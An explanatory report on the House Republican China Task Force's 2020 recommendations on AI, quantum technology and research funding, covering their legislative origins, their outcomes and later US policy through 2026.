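# The House Republican China Task Force's 2020 recommendations on artificial intelligence and emerging technology

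## What was the China Task Force, and what did its technology chapter argue?

The China Task Force was a group of 15 Republican members of the US House of Representatives who drew up a policy toward China in the summer of 2020. Kevin McCarthy, then the House minority leader, announced it on May 7. Michael McCaul of Texas, the senior Republican on the Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired it. The group published its report on September 30, with more than 400 recommendations in six chapters. Chapter IV covers technology, including artificial intelligence, 5G mobile networks, autonomous vehicles and quantum information science (the use of quantum physics for computing, communication and sensing). The Defense Department formed a separate body with the same name in 2021.

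### Why no Democrats took part

The leaders of both parties first planned a joint committee. In The Hill's *McCarthy unveils new GOP-led China task force*, McCarthy said the parties had talked for more than a year, agreed on equal numbers of members, and got as far as naming members before the Democrats withdrew. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet drawing on the Washington Post, dated the withdrawal to February 24, 2020, the day before the planned launch.

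The Democrats' explanation came mainly through unnamed sources. According to Axios' *House Republicans announce new China task force without Democrats* (2020), they told the Post's Josh Rogin that Democrats first disagreed over who would sit on the committee, then decided to stay out because the pandemic had made China too politicized. A senior Democratic aide said the party wanted to hold China accountable but would not go along if China became "the Trump administration's scapegoat for its utter failure". Another aide, in The Hill's *House GOP to launch China probes beyond COVID-19*, said the regular House committees were already working on Chinese disinformation, economic competition and defense in the Indo-Pacific.

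The scapegoat explanation fits the Democrats' refusal in May better than their withdrawal in February. The first reported American death from COVID-19 came on February 29, five days after they withdrew, and President Trump's attacks on China over the virus intensified in the spring. The Democrats may have withdrawn because of the quarrel over members, then refused again in May because of election-year politics.

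McCaul gave a different account in the letter that opens the report. He wrote that Democratic leaders had called the effort "a diversion" and refused to join, but he did not say which leader had used the word. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi used it publicly on May 14, a week after the launch, but The Hill's *Pelosi* (2020) shows that she was talking about Trump's remarks on China, not the task force. If McCaul meant this remark, he misstated its subject. He added that the task force had invited every member of the House to present ideas in July, and that only Republicans came. Jim Banks of Indiana, one of the 15 members, attributed the Democrats' absence to politics and called it foolish.

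### How the task force worked

The members sat on 11 House committees between them. McCarthy's choices included Elise Stefanik, Mike Gallagher and Liz Cheney, then chair of the House Republican Conference. The group divided into six "pillars", one for each chapter of the report: ideological competition, supply chains, national security, technology, economics and energy, and competitiveness.

In an appendix, the China Task Force (2020) listed 67 briefings by 131 people. Sixteen were for the whole group, 40 for the members of particular pillars, and 11 for staff. Most were closed or classified, so the drafters cited public sources where they could. Readers therefore usually can't trace a recommendation to the person who suggested it.

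The appendix also doesn't assign briefers to pillars, but their subjects show who spoke about technology. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, addressed the whole task force in June. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body that Congress had created in the 2019 defense authorization act. Michael Kratsios, the White House chief technology officer, and Kelvin Droegemeier, the director of the White House science office, briefed members. Executives from AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and their trade association, CTIA, briefed members on 5G. Google employees briefed staff on quantum computing, and officials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, briefed staff on standards.

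The only session titled "Artificial Intelligence" was a staff briefing with a single speaker, Charlie Burgoyne of the firm Valkyrie. No listed session was about autonomous vehicles, although the task force noted that the list omits some meetings. So the group heard about technology largely from administration officials and from companies with a financial interest. Mobile carriers, for instance, stood to gain from the chapter's requests for more commercial radio spectrum and faster building permits.

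The task force produced 82 key findings and, by its own description, more than 400 recommendations. Brownstein's *House China Task Force Report Released* (2020), a client alert from a law and lobbying firm, puts the number at 430. The technology chapter contains 14 of the findings and 58 of the recommendations.

### What a recommendation could do

The report had no legal force. A party leader had created the task force, and it could not send bills to the House floor. Republicans were also the minority in the House, though they held the Senate and the White House. The group could still urge colleagues and the administration to support particular bills already moving through Congress.

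According to McCaul's letter, the task force deliberately gave priority to proposals that had support from both parties and had already advanced in Congress. *LaHood Reappointed to the China Task Force*, from Rep. LaHood's office, reports that 64 percent of the 180 legislative recommendations were bipartisan and a third had passed either the House or the Senate. These shares apply only to the legislative proposals, which made up less than half of the total. An aide quoted in Bloomberg's *Congressional Reports Recommend Stiffer Response to China's Rise* went further than McCaul's letter and called most of the 400 recommendations bipartisan.

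The technology chapter follows the same pattern. About half of its recommendations ask Congress to pass a named bill, and one of these bills, the American COMPETE Act, is endorsed under three separate findings. At least eight other recommendations ask the government to continue something it had already begun. Building on existing bills and efforts made the recommendations easier to carry out, but it also makes it hard to credit the task force with the results, because many of the bills had sponsors and momentum before the group finished its work.

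Many of the proposals also depend on the difference between authorization and appropriation. An authorization act permits a program and may set a spending target for it, while an appropriation act provides the money. A program that is authorized but not funded can do little. For example, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, meant to help small carriers replace suspect Chinese equipment, was already law in September 2020, but the task force still had to ask Congress to fund it.

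The most important bill for the chapter was the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 (FY2021 NDAA), which the task force cited as H.R. 6395. Congress passes a defense authorization every year, so members attach other legislation to it that might never get a vote alone. The House version contained the chapter's main AI proposals, along with provisions on quantum threats to national security systems, China's role in technical standards, and space strategy. The House had passed its version in July 2020, two months before the task force reported, and the Senate had passed its own.

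Negotiators settled on a common text in December, and both chambers approved it by large majorities. Trump vetoed it on December 23. Among his objections were that it did not repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post, and that it provided for renaming military bases that honored Confederate officers. The House overrode the veto on December 28 by 322 votes to 87. The Senate followed on January 1, 2021, by 81 to 13, and the act became law. It was the only time Congress overrode a veto in Trump's first term.

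### The argument of the technology chapter

The task force began by arguing that whichever nation leads in AI, wireless communications, quantum technology and other new fields is "likely to shape the world order for the next century". It drew on the reasoning in the NSCAI's 2019 interim report that world leadership goes to the country with the strongest economic base, that this base increasingly depends on innovation, and that innovation will depend on AI. It also cited a Cold War precedent, the 1969 Moon landing, which it believed gave the United States a fundamental edge over the Soviet Union.

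Second, the chapter argues that China has announced its intention to lead. Its main evidence is Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan that names ten priority areas, including information technology, robotics, biopharmaceuticals and new materials. According to the task force, China's leaders want to move their manufacturers into more advanced products and to rely less on foreign companies, and they use government money to acquire firms, people and intellectual property, both legally and illegally. The members also described China's later goals of reaching parity with the United States by 2035 and becoming the world's top economy by 2049, the centenary of Communist rule.

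On AI, the task force cited the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's State Council released in July 2017. The task force wrote that China wanted its AI industry to be worth almost $150 billion "in the next few years" and meant to lead the world in the technology by 2030. That summary gave too early a date for the industry target. The plan set it, at one trillion yuan, for 2030 as well, with much smaller targets for 2020 and 2025.

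Even so, the claim about China's intentions is well supported. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2020), which advises Congress, also concluded that Beijing aims to dominate the newest industries, including AI and biotechnology, and that it presses foreign companies to hand over technology as a condition of entering its market.

The chapter gives less evidence of China's results than of its intentions. The members wrote that the United States "remains the global leader in AI, but that lead is shrinking", but gave no source for the claim that the lead was shrinking. In the same paragraph they conceded that "more information is needed" about how much China invests in AI. They also acknowledged that there was little authoritative information on Chinese funding for quantum technology, though it appeared to run to billions of dollars. The US lead in AI may well have been shrinking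 in 2020, but a published plan and an unknown budget can't establish that. The task force had a stronger case on 5G, where it could point to the Chinese company Huawei's existing position as one of the world's leading equipment suppliers.

The chapter's treatment of autonomous vehicles has a different problem. It uses China to argue for urgency, but the members named the US government's own inaction as the main hurdle to deployment. A single recommendation both calls American companies the most advanced in the world and says the United States "continues to trail other countries" because it has no national approach.

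The chapter's argument ends with a proposed response that draws on Kratsios, who had told Congress that American policy rested on basic research, workforce development, "light-touch regulation" and international engagement. The task force wanted more federal research money, partnerships with industry, fewer regulatory barriers and closer work with allies. It presented this as the opposite of the Chinese model, in which the state sets targets and directs capital toward them. For AI, it wanted the United States to lead in systems that reflect fairness, transparency and civil liberties.

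The chapter's argument is least settled on how far the state should direct industry. To describe the dangers of Made in China 2025, the task force quoted a 2017 US Chamber of Commerce study, which warned that steering capital to chosen technologies risked waste and overcapacity worldwide. That warning is a reason to expect damage to other countries' markets, but also to doubt that the plan would work as intended. Elsewhere in the chapter, the members criticized China's "top-down government controlled industrial policy", yet their cybersecurity section endorses an American "industrial policy" for information and communications technology, a proposal they took from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up. The two positions are compatible if the American policy stays narrow and defensive, as a way of protecting critical supply chains, but the members did not set that limit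 themselves.

The chapter also has findings on cybersecurity, biotechnology, advanced manufacturing, space exploration and consumer privacy. These mostly repeat the same reasoning, first describing a Chinese ambition and then listing pending bills.

### Reception and later history

The task force published its report less than five weeks before the 2020 presidential election. McCaul told The Hill (*House GOP China task force releases recommendations*) that the report was "not a political exercise" and could serve as a blueprint for future Congresses. Bloomberg reported that Democrats were wary of its emphasis on China's role in spreading the coronavirus because they did not want to absolve Trump of blame for the pandemic's toll in the United States.

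The harshest version of this criticism appeared in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. Zhu (2020), in *House panel hit for shifting responsibility*, quoted Julie Tang of the advocacy group Pivot to Peace, who called the Chinese threat manufactured and asked why Republicans had not set up a task force on the pandemic at home. The newspaper had an obvious interest in the story, but the point about timing doesn't depend on who made it. The technology chapter mentions China's handling of the outbreak in three places. None of its 58 recommendations depends on those passages, however, so the criticism applies more to the framing than to the proposals.

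Members of both parties also agreed that China deserved attention. On the same day, the House Intelligence Committee, led by the Democrat Adam Schiff, released a report calling for an overhaul of American intelligence on China. Brownstein, a lobbying firm, predicted that the task force's bipartisan proposals would have "staying power", though lobbying firms have an incentive to tell clients that policy documents matter.

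The China Task Force (2020) issued a revised edition of its report in November. The technology chapter kept every finding and recommendation, with only small changes, such as no longer calling the proposed study of technical standards "bipartisan". Republicans renewed the task force in 2021. In January 2023, when they held the majority, the House voted 365 to 65, with 146 Democrats in favor, to create a select committee on competition with China, chaired by Gallagher, according to The Washington Times (2023).

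## What did it propose on AI, and how much came from the national AI commission?

The technology chapter makes five recommendations on AI. Only one came directly from the NSCAI: a request that Congress pass 11 sections of the House defense bill on how the Defense Department organizes, hires and trains people for AI. The other four came from the Trump administration and from members of other House committees. Three of the five named legislation, and Congress enacted all three, with some changes, by January 1, 2021. The White House finished a fourth item, its guidance on regulation, in November 2020. The fifth was a goal of doubling federal AI research funding over two years.

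### The National AI Initiative Act

In February 2019 President Trump launched the American AI Initiative by executive order, directing agencies to prioritize AI in their research budgets and to open more of their data and computing power to researchers. A later president could revoke that order, so members of Congress tried to put a similar program into law. Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, its senior Republican, introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act in March 2020. An amendment list from the House Armed Services Committee (2020) shows that Kendra Horn, an Oklahoma Democrat, proposed adding a national AI initiative to the defense bill that summer.

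The National AI Initiative Act became law as part of the FY2021 NDAA. It set up a White House office to coordinate AI research across agencies, gave a legal basis to a network of AI research institutes, and supported AI education. Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021), a law firm's analysis, called the defense act's AI measures the most substantial federal AI legislation to that point. AGORA's *National AI Initiative Act* (2021), an entry in a database of AI laws, classes the initiative as applying primarily to government and not to private companies.

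The act's most lasting provision for companies gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. NIST published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, a few weeks late. The framework has four parts for organizations that build or use AI: assign responsibility for AI risks ("govern"), work out where a system will operate and whom it could harm ("map"), test it ("measure"), and decide which risks to reduce or accept ("manage"). NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024.

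No federal law requires companies in general to follow the framework, but some states have given it legal weight. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers a defense to companies that substantially comply with the generative AI supplement. The 2023 text was still current at the start of 2026, although the second Trump administration had ordered changes to it.

### The American COMPETE Act

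This bill did much less than the task force claimed. The task force said it would "facilitate a roadmap for commercial adoption of AI" and remove obstacles to investment. The *American Competitiveness of a More Productive Emerging Tech Economy Act* (2020), as printed in the Congressional Record, ordered the Commerce Department and, for most subjects, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study a series of technologies. For AI, they had to list the industries using it, the agencies with authority over them and the rules already in force, and to check whether foreign governments could exploit the supply chain. They then had to recommend a national strategy and further legislation. The bill itself did not repeal any rules or impose new ones on companies.

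Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, and Bobby Rush, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the bill on August 28, 2020. Nextgov's *Bipartisan Bill Calls for Government-Led Studies Into Emerging Tech Impacts* (2020) described it as a package of several earlier bills. Lawyers at the law firm Wiley, in *Bipartisan Legislation Promises Scrutiny of Tech*, thought the studies could lead to a larger role for the FTC and NIST, which is nearly the opposite of the task force's emphasis on removing obstacles. The studies could have led to either result, depending on what the agencies recommended and whether Congress acted on it.

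The House passed the bill on September 29, the day before the task force published its report. The bill did not get out of a Senate committee, according to LegiScan's *American COMPETE Act* (2020), but Congress put the same program into the year-end appropriations law, which Trump signed on December 27. The agencies had a year to finish the studies and six more months to report. NIST published the collected studies as *American Competitiveness Of a More Productive Emerging Tech Economy Act* (Kimball, Hoehler and colleagues, 2023), well after that deadline. By then ChatGPT had been public for months, and a survey that Congress had ordered in 2020 was unlikely to set the agenda.

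### The White House guidance on regulation

The 2019 executive order had also required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, to advise agencies on regulating AI in the private sector. OMB published draft guidance in January 2020. The task force asked OMB to finalize the guidance, and asked the FTC and the Consumer Product Safety Commission to adopt it too. Both are independent commissions, so the White House had less control over them than over ordinary departments.

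OMB issued the final memorandum on November 17, 2020. It told agencies to avoid measures that would needlessly hamper AI innovation, to weigh costs against benefits, and to consider alternatives such as voluntary standards before writing new rules. Its principles for agencies also included safety, fairness and transparency. Agencies with regulatory powers had until May 2021 to publish plans, but most had published none by the end of 2022. The memorandum shows how the first Trump administration wanted to regulate AI, but it changed little in practice.

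The FTC meanwhile applied its general authority over unfair and deceptive business practices to AI. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, after finding that the company's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

### The Defense Department provisions

The NSCAI's direct contribution was the task force's request to pass sections 217, 222 and 241 to 249 of H.R. 6395. The number of sections, 11, helps to identify their source. Jim Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, said at a hearing on September 17, 2020 that the House bill carried 11 provisions based on the commission's first-quarter recommendations (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021). Most dealt with the AI workforce.

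The commission's other advice that year came too late to be used. It sent its second-quarter recommendations on July 22, a day after the House passed its bill, and a committee aide told Defense Daily that this was too late to include them. Defense One's *66 Ways to Beat China in AI* (2020) reported the third set in October, after the task force had published its report.

NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) started from the view that the government could make little progress on AI unless it improved its hiring and training. The commissioners wanted the department to teach its personnel officers about AI, judge some applicants by samples of their work instead of résumés, and let new recruits start in unclassified offices while they waited for security clearances. They also wanted government laboratories to hire professors part-time. The enacted law contains versions of all these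 ideas.

Congress was more cautious about changing the chain of command. The commission had asked for the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, to report directly to the secretary of defense. The House instead gave responsibility to the deputy secretary and added an outside board, as Langevin explained in Breaking Defense's *HASC Emerging Threats Bolsters JAIC* (2020). The final law kept the deputy secretary in charge and permitted, but did not require, the high-level steering committee on emerging technology that the commission had wanted. The Pentagon folded the center into a new digital and AI office in 2022.

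The task force was connected to the commission partly through its members. Elise Stefanik, a task force member, told the September hearing that she had introduced the House bill to create such a commission on March 20, 2018. She and Langevin have both described themselves as leaders of the effort that created the NSCAI, and in 2020 they sponsored the 11 amendments. Stefanik was also the subcommittee's senior Republican, and two other task force members, Mike Gallagher and Jim Banks, sat on it. So the task force was endorsing work that some of its members had already helped write into the House bill.

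This makes it unlikely that the task force's support decided the outcome. Defense Daily's *HASC Adds NDAA Amendments Based On Recommendations From AI, Cyber Commissions* reported that the Armed Services Committee had approved the defense bill unanimously after adding the amendments. The next year, the committee adopted another 11 of Langevin and Stefanik's amendments based on the commission's work for the fiscal 2022 act, according to Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*.

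The commission's wider influence was on the chapter's reasoning. The task force quoted the commission's 2019 interim report and Eric Schmidt's warning about a world shaped by China's view of technology and authoritarian rule. The chapter claimed that the American lead was shrinking but gave no estimate of its size. Schmidt offered one at the September hearing, though it was only one expert's judgment. He called China a peer in AI and said it was within a year or two of the United States but not yet ahead in most areas.

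The task force followed the White House more closely than it followed the commission on research funding. The commission wanted to double non-defense AI research funding in fiscal 2021, while the task force accepted the White House's two-year schedule for doubling it.

### How the plan compares with others of the time

The NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021, was far more ambitious than the task force's AI section. The commissioners proposed raising non-defense AI research spending to $32 billion a year by 2026, whereas the task force's target was about $2 billion.

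The commissioners also proposed a new White House technology council, led by the vice president, and a national academy to train digital specialists for government service. Congress has not created the academy. The task force's AI section relied on the coordinating office, fellowships and school curricula in the Initiative Act.

The task force and the NSCAI differed most on immigration. The NSCAI treated foreign scientists as an American advantage and proposed green cards for foreigners who earn doctorates in science and technology at American universities. None of the task force's five AI recommendations mentions immigration, and its AI section didn't discuss recruiting foreign scientists or what the country would lose by failing to recruit them. Its national security chapter discussed Chinese researchers largely as a theft risk. It asked for stricter visa screening in sensitive fields and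 a law denying green cards to members of the Chinese Communist Party, with an exemption for involuntary membership. A country can screen for spies and still recruit more scientists. In 2022 the House passed a green-card exemption for foreign scientists with doctorates, but it was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

The Future of Defense Task Force, a bipartisan panel of the House Armed Services Committee led by Banks and the Massachusetts Democrat Seth Moulton, reported in the same week. It too called on the United States to win the AI race (Edwards, 2020, *Future of Defense Task Force Report Calls for US to Lead AI*), and it took the Manhattan Project as its model. But it also proposed that the United States lead negotiations on a global treaty, like the Geneva Conventions, to limit the use of AI. The China Task Force's AI section has no comparable proposal. Banks belonged to both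 groups, so Republican concern about China did not by itself rule out such a treaty.

### "Trustworthy AI" and autonomous weapons

The task force used the phrase "trustworthy AI" several times without defining it. It came closest to a definition when it appealed to fairness, transparency and civil liberties. In this sense, a trustworthy system is one that a democracy would be willing to use on its own citizens, in contrast to Chinese surveillance. The concern was real, but it has little to do with whether a system works.

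NIST's later framework used a broader meaning that also covers whether a system is reliable, safe, secure and explainable. Neither the task force's AI section nor its section on military modernization discusses accidents, testing for dangerous behavior, or the possibility that people could lose control of an advanced system.

In the national security chapter, the task force recommended substantial investment in AI and "lethal autonomous weapons", along with long-range strike and directed-energy weapons, to gain superiority early in a conflict. A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without further human action. The recommendation sets no conditions on human control or testing, and it doesn't mention the risk that automated systems on two sides could escalate a crisis faster than commanders could stop it.

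American policy already included such conditions. A 2012 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In February 2020 the department adopted ethical principles for AI, one of which is that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The task force may have taken these safeguards for granted. But it recommended continuing many other existing policies, and it could have done the same here.

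People close to the task force discussed the problem at a hearing that same month, on September 17. Schmidt, describing the view of his vice chairman, Robert Work, said that weapons should not fire without human intervention. He added that the military had a "human in the loop" rule for that reason. This overstated the directive, which requires human judgment but not human approval of every shot. Stefanik said that standards, accountability and an appropriate level of human oversight would be critical to public trust.

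The NSCAI's final report took a position on autonomous weapons between a ban and the task force's unconditional support. The commissioners opposed a global ban, partly because they doubted Russia or China would comply, but they wanted rigorous testing, talks with both countries about escalation, and a clear American statement that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

### Self-driving cars and facial recognition

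Two bills outside the AI section show the task force's approach to regulation most clearly. It endorsed the SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 8350, an autonomous vehicle bill that the Ohio Republican Bob Latta had introduced a week before the report came out. The bill would have barred states from setting their own rules on the design and performance of self-driving cars, leaving those to the federal government. It would also have raised the limit of 2,500 vehicles a year that a manufacturer could sell under exemptions from existing safety standards, and required manufacturers to submit safety assessments.

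The House had passed an earlier version by voice vote in 2017, but it stalled in the Senate, where some Democrats objected to its safety provisions and to limits on passengers' right to sue. The 2020 bill never left committee. Latta brought the idea back in 2021, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up another version in early 2026.

The task force warned that the United States would "cede leadership" to China if Congress failed to act. Congress did not act, yet American companies opened commercial driverless taxi services in several cities under state rules. Chinese companies also expanded, and a national law might have sped up American deployment, but the lack of one was not the barrier the task force described.

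The task force wanted a study of facial recognition. H.R. 6929, a bill by the Georgia Republican Buddy Carter, called for the Commerce Department and the FTC to examine how industry and government used the technology and the harm it could do. The bill was part of a package from Republicans on the Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Security Industry Association's *SIA Supports Commonsense Legislation Addressing Facial Recognition* (2020) welcomed it on behalf of companies that sell such equipment. Some Democrats proposed a moratorium on federal use of the technology that summer. Schmidt, a supporter of AI, told the September hearing that face recognition was "full of biases" that did not fit American rules.

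Congress left facial recognition out of the studies in the American COMPETE Act, and Carter's bill died at the end of the session. He reintroduced it in June 2021, and according to BillTrack50's *Advancing Facial Recognition Technology Act* (2021), that version died in January 2023.

The two bills show that the task force was ready to override state rules it thought were slowing an industry down, but wanted more information before limiting technologies that threatened individuals. Seeking information first is defensible when the harms are uncertain, but a study does not commit anyone to act, and Congress did not order this one.

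### The 2025 AI Action Plan and later policy

Federal policy moved away from this approach under President Biden and then largely returned to it. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025.

The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, that July. Much of it would have been familiar to the task force. It treated competition with China as the main reason for urgency and called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster military adoption of AI, and voluntary standards from NIST. The plan also directed the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation.

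The plan dropped part of what the task force had meant by trustworthiness. It instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and free speech than on fairness. It also extended the logic of the SELF DRIVE Act to AI in general by proposing that agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award certain funds. In December 2025 Trump went further with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a single national framework.

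The 2025 plan addressed safety issues that the task force had not. It called for research into how AI systems reach their outputs (interpretability) and how to control them, because developers could not fully explain how their most advanced models worked. It also asked the government to test those models for national security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

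## How much federal research money did it seek for AI, quantum computing and basic science?

The China Task Force endorsed plans to double three research budgets. Funding for non-defense AI research would rise from $973 million to almost $2 billion in two years. Funding for quantum information science would double by fiscal 2022, and funding for basic research at four civilian agencies would double over ten years. The first two targets came from the Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2021 and the third from a House bill. The task force also wanted subsidies for chip factories and tax breaks for corporate research, but it gave no total amount for either.

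### The three targets

| Research | Starting point | Target | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-defense AI | $973 million | Almost $2 billion in two years | About 41 percent |
| Quantum information science | Not stated; $699 million requested for fiscal 2021 | Double by fiscal 2022 | About 41 percent |
| Basic research at four agencies | Not stated | Double in ten years | About 7 percent |

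Doubling AI and quantum funding in two years would require it to grow by about 41 percent a year, while doubling basic research funding in ten years would require growth of about 7 percent a year. The AI and quantum targets involved far less money, however.

The AI target was specific about dollars but unclear about which research it covered. The $973 million covered only non-defense research, while the recommendation refers to investments "across the civilian and defense agencies". Whether Congress met the target could therefore depend on which programs it counted.

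The quantum target doesn't specify a baseline. The $699 million was the administration's request for 2021, the first of the two years. If funding had grown evenly, it would have started just under $500 million and ended just under $1 billion. Treating the request as the baseline would wrongly put the target at $1.4 billion.

The basic research target came from H.R. 5685, the Securing American Leadership in Science and Technology Act, which Frank Lucas, the senior Republican on the House Science Committee, introduced in January 2020. It covered the National Science Foundation (NSF), NIST, the Energy Department's Office of Science, and a research office at NOAA, the federal agency for weather and the oceans. According to *House Science Committee Republicans Introduce Legislation to Increase Investment in Scientific Research* (2020), a notice from AERA, an association of education researchers,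 the bill called for an overall budget of $13 billion for NSF, which funds much of the research at American universities.

Lucas presented the bill as a response to Chinese competition and climate change, according to the House Science Committee's announcement at the time. The task force's summary of the bill mentions neither the climate aim nor inflation. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, a budget that doubled in dollars over a decade would buy about 64 percent more research at the end.

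### Why an authorized doubling may not happen

H.R. 5685 would only have authorized the spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year for ten years. The task force therefore asked Congress to "pass and support funding for" the bill.

Appropriators also have to fund research through bills that pay for many other things. One bill funds NSF, NIST and NOAA along with NASA, the FBI and the Census Bureau, and another funds the Energy Department. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* describes a draft of the first bill that totals $81.1 billion, including $24.9 billion for NASA and $11.5 billion for the FBI. A much larger NSF budget would require a larger total or less money for the other agencies.

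In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation*, Widder (2026) traced twenty years of authorization bills, up to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and complained that they "loaded the agency with obligations and never sent the money". Widder has spent his career arguing for NSF and would like it to have more money, but he partly blames the agency's supporters, himself included, and credits the appropriations committees with defending NSF when the White House did not. His account suggests that an unfunded authorization can be worse than none, because the agency has to pay for its new duties out of its existing budget.

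### The evidence on Chinese and American spending

The task force based its case for more money mainly on figures from the National Science Board, which governs NSF and publishes research statistics. The board estimated that China passed the United States in total research and development spending in 2019. Between 2000 and 2017, the American share of the world total fell from 37 percent to 25 percent. Chinese public spending rose by 56 percent between 2011 and 2016, while US government spending fell by 12 percent.

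These figures support the claim that China was catching up quickly. Its public spending grew by about 9 percent a year over those five years, faster than even H.R. 5685 would have increased American basic research. The US share of the world total fell, but the task force acknowledged that total US spending had grown, mostly because companies spent more. The growth rates don't show how much each government spent, and any comparison of totals depends on how one converts yuan into dollars.

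Basic research seeks new knowledge without a particular product in view. The United States spent $92 billion on it in 2017, and China spent $27 billion. Most Chinese research money went to experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new or better products. So the task force was asking for more money in the area where the United States already had its largest lead.

There is a reasonable argument for doing that. Companies invest too little in basic research because their competitors can use the results and discoveries may take decades to pay off. It would also be odd to cut back on a strength because a rival is still behind. But the argument would hold even if China spent nothing, and the numbers don't establish that doubling is the right amount. The $92 billion also includes private money, so it doesn't measure the federal contribution. Nor do spending figures measure which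 country got more useful science for its money.

China may have overtaken the United States in research spending later than the 2019 estimate. The task force wrote only that China had "likely" moved ahead, and the American Institute of Physics, in its coverage of the 2027 budget, said China had done so "recently". That word is loose, but few people would use it in 2026 for something that happened seven years earlier.

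### Why quantum computers threaten encryption

The task force made a more specific security case for quantum research, warning that one quantum algorithm could break the public-key cryptography that protects internet transactions. It was almost certainly referring to a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994.

In a public-key system, anyone can use a published key to lock a message, but only the holder of the matching private key can open it. In RSA, a widely used version, the public key contains a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who could recover the primes could work out the private key. If the number is large enough, there is no known way to recover them on an ordinary computer in a practical amount of time.

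Shor's method finds a number's prime factors by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders, which are 7, 4, 13 and 1 before the cycle repeats. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. With larger numbers, the neighbors of the halfway remainder usually share a factor with the number being factored, and an ordinary computer can extract that factor quickly.

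The hard part is finding the length of the cycle when the number has hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can hold many powers at once in a combined state, called a superposition, and then make them interfere like waves so that the length of the cycle stands out. This requires a large machine with very few errors, which the task force conceded was "far beyond the current level of technology".

The task force still wanted the country to move to post-quantum encryption, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers have no known way to solve quickly. Waiting would be risky because a spy can copy encrypted files now and read them years later, once a capable quantum computer exists. Replacing the encryption in government and commercial systems also takes a long time.

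### The quantum proposals

The first of the chapter's six recommendations on quantum technology was to fully fund the National Quantum Initiative Act, which President Trump signed in 2018. The act created an office to coordinate federal research, set up research centers under NSF and the Energy Department, assigned NIST work on quantum standards, and established a consortium with industry. It authorized $1.2 billion over five years, or an average of $240 million a year. The administration's $699 million request for one year was nearly three times that, so it probably covered much research outside the act's programs. The task force described the doubling as applying to quantum research in general in one place and to the initiative's activities in another.

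Two other proposals dealt with infrastructure for quantum research. The QUEST Act, H.R. 8303, would have given scientists access to American quantum computers through a merit-based competition, which would also have brought customers to the companies that own the machines. The Quantum Network Infrastructure Act, H.R. 8279, would have started an Energy Department program on networks that transmit information using quantum effects, as groundwork for a more secure "quantum internet".

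H.R. 6919, the Advancing Quantum Computing Act, mainly called for a study of commercial benefits and risks. The task force also wanted each military service to have a quantum center like the Air Force's in Rome, New York, working on problems that quantum computers might help solve within three to five years.

The task force also recommended that the Defense Department assess the threat that quantum computing posed to national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks, as section 1614 of the House defense bill required. This was a sensible first step, but none of the six recommendations set a date for replacing vulnerable encryption in those systems or in the banks and hospitals that use the same methods. Although the task force had explained why the encryption needed replacing, it proposed much more for building quantum technology than for defending against it.

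The task force's evidence of a race also mixed quantum communication with quantum computing. The Chinese achievements it cited, a quantum satellite and a network between Beijing and Shanghai, were in communication. The main American achievement was in computing. In 2019, scientists at Google and the University of California, Santa Barbara, ran an algorithm much faster than the best supercomputer could simulate it. Each country could therefore claim to lead in one of the fields, and progress on the satellite would not bring China much closer to breaking codes.

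The National Quantum Initiative was planned to run for ten years, but Congress authorized its spending for only five. Nextgov/FCW's *Senate committee approves quantum reauthorization bill with 7 amendments* (2026) reports that the act expired in the fall of 2023. Congress often keeps funding programs after their authorization lapses, but the agencies then have no current spending targets to cite.

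Senators Todd Young (R-Ind.) and Maria Cantwell (D-Wash.) led a new attempt to renew the National Quantum Initiative Act in January 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee approved their bill unanimously on April 14, according to *Led by Young and Cantwell, National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act Unanimously Passes* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026). One amendment would extend the research to related fields such as materials science and fabrication. The House Science Committee then passed its own version. The two texts still differed in several ways and both needed floor votes, according to *House Committee Passes Their Version of the U.S. National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization* (Quantum Computing Report).

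In June 2026, Trump separately signed two executive orders, one meant to protect existing infrastructure from a future quantum computer and the other to speed up research (Kelley, 2026, *Trump signs 2 orders to prepare the US for a quantum future*). Neither order could appropriate money, but the first addressed the problem that the 2020 recommendations had mostly left to an assessment.

### Subsidies for chips and tax breaks for research

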